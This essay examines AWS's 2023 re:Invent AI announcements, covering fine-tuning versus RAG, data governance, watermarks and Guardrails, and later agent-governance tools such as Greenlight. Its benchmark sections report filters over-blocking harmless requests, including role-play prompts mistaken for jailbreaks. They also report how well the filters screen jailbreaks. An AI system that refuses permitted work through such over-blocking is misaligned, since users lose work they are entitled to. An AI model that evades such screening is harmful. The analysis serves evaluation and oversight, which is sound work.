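Sivasubramanian's argument that a company's data sets it apart follows from his argument about model choice, because no company gains a lasting advantage from a model that its competitors can also rent.

Two of the keynote's guests, Booking.com and Intuit, illustrate the argument. A new travel company could rent the same model as Booking.com, but its trip planner would have no guest reviews to draw on. Intuit makes tax and bookkeeping software, so it handles financial records that no model developer could collect from the web. Intuit must also keep control of those records.

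The argument is weaker for other companies, whose data may not be rare or well organised. Even Booking.com's reviews are public, so its booking records are probably more exclusive. A new general model can also outperform a customised older one. Customers did no work to get the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, so a company that had spent months adapting the older model might have done better to wait.

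The two halves of Sivasubramanian's advice conflict somewhat, because the more work a company puts into adapting one model, the harder it is to switch to another. The difficulty of switching depends on how the company adapted the model.

### Two routes for a document

To fine-tune a model on its product sheets, a hardware shop first turns them into labelled examples. For a cordless drill, the input is the specifications and the desired output is a well-written description. The staff put examples for many products in AWS's online storage. Bedrock then copies the chosen model and trains the copy on them, adjusting its parameters so that its descriptions come closer to the desired ones. The shop gets a private model that writes in the house style, and the original model stays unchanged.

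That model no longer holds the sheet as a document, so nobody can open the sheet there and correct the drill's price. Removing the drill would mean training again without it. When a better model comes out, the shop has to repeat the whole process.

With RAG, the shop points Knowledge Bases at its folder of product sheets. The software splits the text into passages, converts each one into an embedding and saves it in a vector database, which can search by meaning. When a customer asks which drill can handle brick, the software converts the question into an embedding too, finds the passages whose embeddings are closest and adds them to the prompt.

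If the price changes, the shop replaces the sheet and updates the database. It can also switch models and keep its documents. RAG therefore fits the advice to stay flexible much better than fine-tuning does. RAG's weak point is the search, because if it returns the wrong sheet, the model may still answer confidently from it.

Fine-tuning is usually better for style and for tasks a company repeats many times, and RAG is usually better for facts that change, though a company can use both. Amazon's examples in 2023 followed this division, with fine-tuning for a retailer's brand style and RAG for chatbots that answer questions.

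AWS has since added ways to customise models more deeply. Data Phoenix reported that AWS brought reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock at re:Invent 2025, which trains a model by scoring its answers instead of showing it the right ones. Amazon also introduced Nova Forge, which lets companies include their own data while a model is still in training, according to The Decoder. A company that customises models this deeply ties itself more closely to Amazon.

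### Finding and sharing data

Before anyone can use the product sheet, they have to find it and have permission to read it. Amazon DataZone, which AWS released in October 2023, is a catalogue for this purpose. The team that owns a dataset publishes an entry describing the data. Colleagues can find the entry without being able to read the data, and can ask the owner for access. If the owner approves, DataZone sets the permissions in the underlying storage.

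A RAG system has to respect the same permissions. Otherwise, a chatbot that can search every folder in the company might show the salary list to anyone who asks.

Clean Rooms ML is for data that belongs to two companies. Suppose an airline wants to find hotel site users who resemble its frequent flyers. The hotel site supplies records of what its users do, and AWS trains a private model on them. The airline supplies a small sample of its best customers, and the model picks out the hotel users most like them, which marketers call lookalike modelling.

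Keeping the raw records private protects people, but only partly. Whoever receives the list still learns something new about each person on it, namely that they behave like the airline's frequent flyers. Those people may not know that the list exists.

### The promise about training

Many companies worried in 2023 that confidential text typed into an AI product might end up in a model their competitors also used. In its press release, Amazon promised that neither AWS nor the outside model providers would use inputs to or outputs from Bedrock to train their base models. It added that AWS encrypts customers' data in storage and in transit.

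The promise is clear and valuable, but it covers only the training of base models on Bedrock. It doesn't cover how long AWS keeps a prompt, who may read one during an investigation into misuse, or what happens in other AWS products. Because a press release is not a contract, a customer should rely on the service terms in force when it signs, including any that apply to the particular model.

Customers can't easily check that a provider is keeping such a promise. A company that runs an open-weight model such as Ergo on its own machines doesn't have to, because its prompts never reach Amazon. This gives it about as much control over its data as a company can have, but Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and needs expensive hardware.

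### Where control of data stops

A model can give false answers even when a company governs its data well. The hardware shop could set every permission correctly, and its chatbot could still quote last year's price from an old sheet or invent a guarantee. Hinchcliffe warns that a very capable model can still be "overconfident about what it knows" and "careless with authority".

Permissions also don't determine how a model handles data it is allowed to see. In Bien's test, both models were allowed to read the podcast transcript, which touched on a topic personal to the guest. Opus asked whether to leave the topic out of the summary, while Ergo included it without asking. But Ergo opened the pages it linked to and found that one start-up's team was joining another company. Opus inferred the same addresses from the companies' names without opening the pages, and disclosed this. One run of each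 model is too little to judge which is more careful in general.

Amazon claimed that RAG makes responses more accurate, which is plausible because a model given the relevant text has less need to guess. Sivasubramanian did not claim that governed data would make AI truthful or safe, so a company that treats its data controls as its safety plan is assuming more than he claimed.

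## Responsible use as safeguards built into products

AWS sold other safety tools, but Sivasubramanian spent little of his keynote on them. According to M+E Daily, he said that AWS was offering "built-in mitigations for toxicity and bias" and that the invisible watermark on Titan Image Generator's pictures was meant to help reduce misinformation. He said the watermark built on the commitments Amazon had made at the White House.

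Amazon and six other AI companies made those voluntary commitments in July 2023. Their promises included testing models before release, reporting publicly on what their models can and can't do, and developing watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-made sound and images. The commitments carried no penalties for companies that broke them. Amazon kept its promise about watermarks within about four months, at least for its own image generator.

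Sivasubramanian said that AWS was among the first to release such watermarks widely. SiliconANGLE's *AWS rolls out new Titan AI models for image and text generation* (2023) noted that Google's Imagen and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator also marked their images. No invisible watermark is completely reliable, so the lack of one doesn't prove that an image is genuine. Amazon released a newer image model, Nova Canvas, in December 2024, and it is unclear whether AWS still offers Titan Image Generator.

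The mitigations for toxicity and bias are harder to judge. AWS's *Announcing new tools and capabilities to enable responsible AI innovation*, a blog post from the same day, mentions careful selection of training data, filters on user requests and model outputs, and work to make the people in the model's images more diverse. But CyberTalk's *Amazon announces Titan Image Generator at AWS re:Invent* reports that Amazon declined to say where the training images came from, or whether their creators had agreed or been paid. Outsiders so had little basis for checking how well AWS had selected the images.

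### Service Cards and copyright cover

The blog post also describes two measures that are written documents rather than software. One is the AI Service Card, which AWS introduced in 2022 to explain what a service is for, its limitations, how AWS designed it and how to get good results from it. AWS added five cards that week, one for its language model Titan Text and the others for services that find personal data in text, detect toxic speech, check that a face on camera belongs to a live person, and draft clinical notes.

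The other measure is copyright indemnity. If someone sues a customer for copyright infringement over the output of a listed Amazon service, AWS will defend the case and pay any judgment or settlement, provided the customer used the service responsibly. The list had eight entries, including four Titan models for text and embeddings. Titan Image Generator, the product with the most obvious questions about its training data, was not covered at launch, presumably because it was still in preview. Other companies' models, such as Claude, were not covered either.

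Indemnity is valuable to a business that fears a lawsuit, but it mostly moves the legal risk from the customer to Amazon. The only benefit to an artist whose work a model has copied is that Amazon has more money than the customer to pay damages.

### How Guardrails works

AWS illustrates Guardrails, Selipsky's launch of the day before, with a bank that doesn't want its online assistant to give investment advice.

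The bank first defines a denied topic by describing it in ordinary language, for example "recommendations about where to put money in order to earn a return". It then sets a threshold for each of four kinds of harmful content: hate, insults, sexual content and violence. A stricter threshold blocks more borderline messages.

Suppose a customer asks whether to move their savings into shares. Guardrails compares the question with the bank's rules, finds that it falls under the denied topic and blocks it. Another customer might ask what a sensible 40-year-old does with a spare £20,000, and Guardrails might not recognise that as the same topic. The model would then write an answer, which Guardrails would check before the customer saw it. This second check also catches forbidden answers to harmless questions.

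The bank can apply the same guardrail to several models, including ones it has fine-tuned, and can create different guardrails for different applications. In the preview, Guardrails handled only English text.

Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock was convenient because it blocked forbidden messages automatically, without the customer having to write code for that step. Futurum Group's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock Show AWS Gets Generative AI*, an early favorable article, called it more advanced than Microsoft's and Google's filters because it offered "prevention, not detection". That phrase misdescribes the product, which has to detect a forbidden message before it can prevent anyone from seeing it. Futurum discloses that it has done business with many technology companies, including those in the article.

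### What a stricter filter costs

Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank's assistant handles 100,000 messages, of which 500 break the rules. A filter that catches 88% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages will stop 440 violations, miss 60, and block 1,990 harmless messages. Because violations are so rare, fewer than one in five of its blocks are correct, even though both rates seem good.

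If a looser setting catches 75% of the violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless messages, it stops 375 violations, misses 125 and blocks about 500 harmless ones. The strict setting stops 65 more violations but blocks nearly 1,500 more harmless messages, or about 23 for each extra violation stopped. A bank might accept that to avoid giving unlawful advice, but a clothes shop probably wouldn't just to avoid a few insults.

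The trade-off is worse for some kinds of messages than others. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems that screen messages to or from language models. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells such systems. On plainly harmful requests, the best system caught 94.9% and flagged none of the harmless ones, though the test left out borderline cases. Jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, were much harder to screen. Lakera Guard caught the most, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests phrased in similar ways.

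Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared several platforms' guardrails and found that they often wrongly flagged ordinary requests to review computer code as threats.

### The case for letting customers set the rules

A novelist's writing tool has to allow violence that a homework helper for children should block. It makes sense to let the company building the product write these rules, because the company that trained the model can't know which kind of product will use it.

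Guardrails also lets a company apply the same rules to every model it uses. Safety training differs from one developer to the next, so a bank that switched models could find its assistant discussing topics it used to refuse. A separate layer of rules makes that less likely, so Guardrails complements Sivasubramanian's argument for switching models freely.

Amazon adds that building such protection from scratch requires deep expertise and can take months. With Guardrails, a small firm without a safety team can describe a topic in a sentence and have some protection the same day. CRN reported that Guardrails works with AWS's monitoring service, so the firm can also see what it is blocking.

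### Who is responsible

Customers must decide much of the policy that AWS's filter applies. They can describe a topic in a sentence, but deciding what that sentence should say is harder. The bank, for example, must work out where information about a savings account ends and investment advice begins, which is partly a legal question.

If the assistant gives bad advice anyway and someone loses money, Anthropic, AWS and the bank could each reasonably blame the other two. Anthropic trained the model, AWS ran it and supplied the filter that missed the answer, and the bank wrote the rule.

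Scholars of AI governance have written about this division of roles, though not about the keynote. Ansari (2026) reviews the debate in *Beyond Training* and notes that a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it are generally different parties. Ansari cites Kontosis's point that the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but leaves largely unresolved who is responsible for harm once a model is in use. Ansari also cites Williams and colleagues, who regard companies that adapt other people's models as an essential link in the chain but would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating the adapting companies directly.

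Heim and colleagues, also in Ansari's review, argue for a larger role for cloud providers, which could help regulators by securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. On this view, AWS would have duties of its own as well as tools to sell, a more demanding idea of responsibility than the one it presented in 2023.

A second objection is that Guardrails filters a model's output without changing the model's capabilities. Anyone who uses the same model without the guardrail gets unfiltered output. But keeping the filter outside the model has an advantage. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove protections within a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can remain in place. A careful company would want both kinds of protection.

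The more serious objection concerns severe risks from advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, which none of the preview's four content categories addressed. A customer could add them as denied topics, but a customer with bad intentions would leave Guardrails off. A similar limit appears in Ansari's assessment of 20 ways to govern models in use, which include filters, monitoring and verification. Most rely on technology already on the market, but they are ready only if the company deploying the model cooperates and its users have limited skill and resources.

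Guardrails can protect a well-meaning company from harmful messages by its users and harmful answers by its model, but it can't do much to protect the public from a company that misuses the model.

AWS can fairly reply that Guardrails was only one part of its approach. It pointed to its support for the White House commitments and for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and said it had trained its Titan models to detect and block harmful content. In February 2025, Amazon published a Frontier Model Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in three areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research). The framework commits Amazon not to release a model that crosses a threshold unless adequate safeguards are in place.

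The framework addresses much of the objection for the models Amazon develops. But AWS also sells many models from other companies through Bedrock, and for those the public depends mainly on the developers' own safety policies and any conditions AWS sets for selling them.

### How well Guardrails performs

Three outside groups tested Guardrails in 2025 and 2026. All three have ties to companies that sell competing products, so their rankings may be biased.

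Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, ran the broadest test. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 safety policies written by governments, companies and professional bodies. They had language models with few safety restrictions write messages that broke each rule, and paired these with harmless messages on the same subjects. They then tested 19 guardrail systems on the resulting examples, which numbered more than 100,000. Most of the researchers work at universities, but two have posts at Virtue AI, a guardrail vendor.

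The table gives some of the results. Recall is the share of violations a system caught. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of the system's flags that were correct. A perfect F1 score is 100.

| Area | Guardrails: recall | Guardrails: F1 | Best F1 of the 19 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 79.7% | 80.2 | 89.1 |
| Finance | 53.0% | 64.1 | 90.4 |
| Law | 33.1% | 46.0 | 80.2 |
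| Messaging on social media | 27.9% | 39.1 | 76.8 |
| EU AI Act | 27.1% | 28.3 | 67.9 |

Guardrails caught most of the cybersecurity violations but missed nearly half of those in finance, the field AWS used in its example. It still beat the filters from Microsoft and OpenAI in every area. The results depend on how the researchers configured each product, so a bank that wrote good denied topics might do better. But about half of the test messages were harmful, a larger share than in real traffic, so more of the flags would be wrong in practice.

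*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) examines the balance between safety and usefulness. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Guardrails scored 0.994 on a set of advanced jailbreaks and 0.785 on WildJailbreak, a public collection of attacks. It took about a fifth of a second per message, much less than most of the general-purpose language models doing the same job. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which included its own guardrail in the test.

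In tests on harmless prompts, Guardrails scored 0.978 on one set but only 0.112 on another, Awesome ChatGPT Prompts. If every prompt in that set was harmless, as the design implies, Guardrails blocked more than nine in ten. This is probably because many of the prompts ask the model to play a role, which is also a common jailbreak technique. A company whose product relies on role-play, such as a language tutor, would want to test for this before buying.

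The newest of the three, *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (2026), compares a product called DKnownAI Guard with three competitors, using human judgements as the standard. Guardrails let through 89.8% of the harmless messages, just behind DKnownAI Guard's 90.4%. Guardrails blocked about one in ten harmless messages, but the testers had chosen ones that resembled harmful messages, so the rate for everyday messages should be lower.

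AWS's figures are hard to compare with any of these. When Guardrails became generally available, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters* said that it blocked "as much as 85% more harmful content" than the protection built into some models. The total blocked depends on how much the model already stops. If a model alone stops 50 of 100 harmful messages, 85% more brings the total to about 92, but if it stops only 10, the total is below 19. AWS later reported "up to 88%" accuracy in detecting harmful images and text, but that figure is a best case and doesn't show how many harmless items the filter blocked.

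### From filters to rules for agents

Guardrails left preview on 23 April 2024, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The full release added filters for criminal activity and jailbreaks, and lists of forbidden words. It could also recognise personal data, so a company could have a model summarise a customer's call with the name, email address and booking number hidden. Customers can now also use Guardrails with models outside Bedrock.

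In April 2025 AWS added image filters and let a company's administrators make guardrails compulsory for its staff and applications. It also added a monitoring mode, which AWS News Feed's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* (2025) describes as a way to analyse a guardrail before deploying it. This is a sensible answer to over-blocking, since a company can see which harmless messages the guardrail would have blocked.

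Another addition, automated reasoning checks, deals with false answers rather than offensive ones. The customer supplies a policy, and the software turns it into logical rules. Suppose a bank lets people close a new savings account without a fee during the first 14 days. If its assistant tells someone on day 20 that closing is free, the software can show that the answer contradicts the rule. AI Radar's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats AWS's figure of 99% accuracy. The logic is sound, but the software can mistranslate the policy or the answer into logic, and the bank can write the wrong policy.

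AI agents pose a different problem because they take actions as well as produce text. An agent could transfer money to the wrong account even if its messages were polite. In June 2026 AWS made Guardrails available at the gateway between agents and the tools they use, where it can block a request before the tool receives it. Another new option lets developers run individual checks at any step of an agent's work. According to AI Radar, it returns scores between 0 and 1 and lets the developer decide whether to block, retry or continue. Futurum had treated that kind of design as a weakness of Microsoft's and Google's products.

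At re:Invent 2026, Matt Garman argued that even tiny error rates are too high for agents. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes his example of an agent that runs its loop 1,000 times with a 0.1% chance of error each time. Garman put its chance of finishing without an error at about 35%. The correct figure is nearly 37% (0.999^1,000), assuming errors are independent and the agent never corrects one. His point is sound, and it also applies to filters, because a filter that misses a small share of bad actions will eventually let one through.

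AWS's answer was Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning to check what agents do. Customers write rules in plain language, and the service turns them into exact ones. It then blocks any tool request that would break them, according to Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Greenlight also looks for gaps and conflicts, including permissions that are safe separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and email outsiders could leak the records without exceeding either permission.

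Faye (2026), in *AWS executives*, gives the example of an airline that rebooks 100,000 passengers a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 of them. Greenlight suggested a rule that the agent must leave no passenger stranded, and proved that the rule held. The proof is a much stronger guarantee than a filter can give, but it covers only the rule as written. Someone still has to define "stranded" and decide whether it includes a passenger whose new flight leaves three days later.

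Greenlight suits rules that a company can state exactly, such as a limit on refunds. It suits the bank's ban on investment advice less well, because the hard part there is interpreting what somebody means. It may also require more expertise than AWS promised Guardrails would in 2023. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that the service is still in preview and that Garman told an audience of consulting and technology firms that customers "really need your help" to put such tools into practice.
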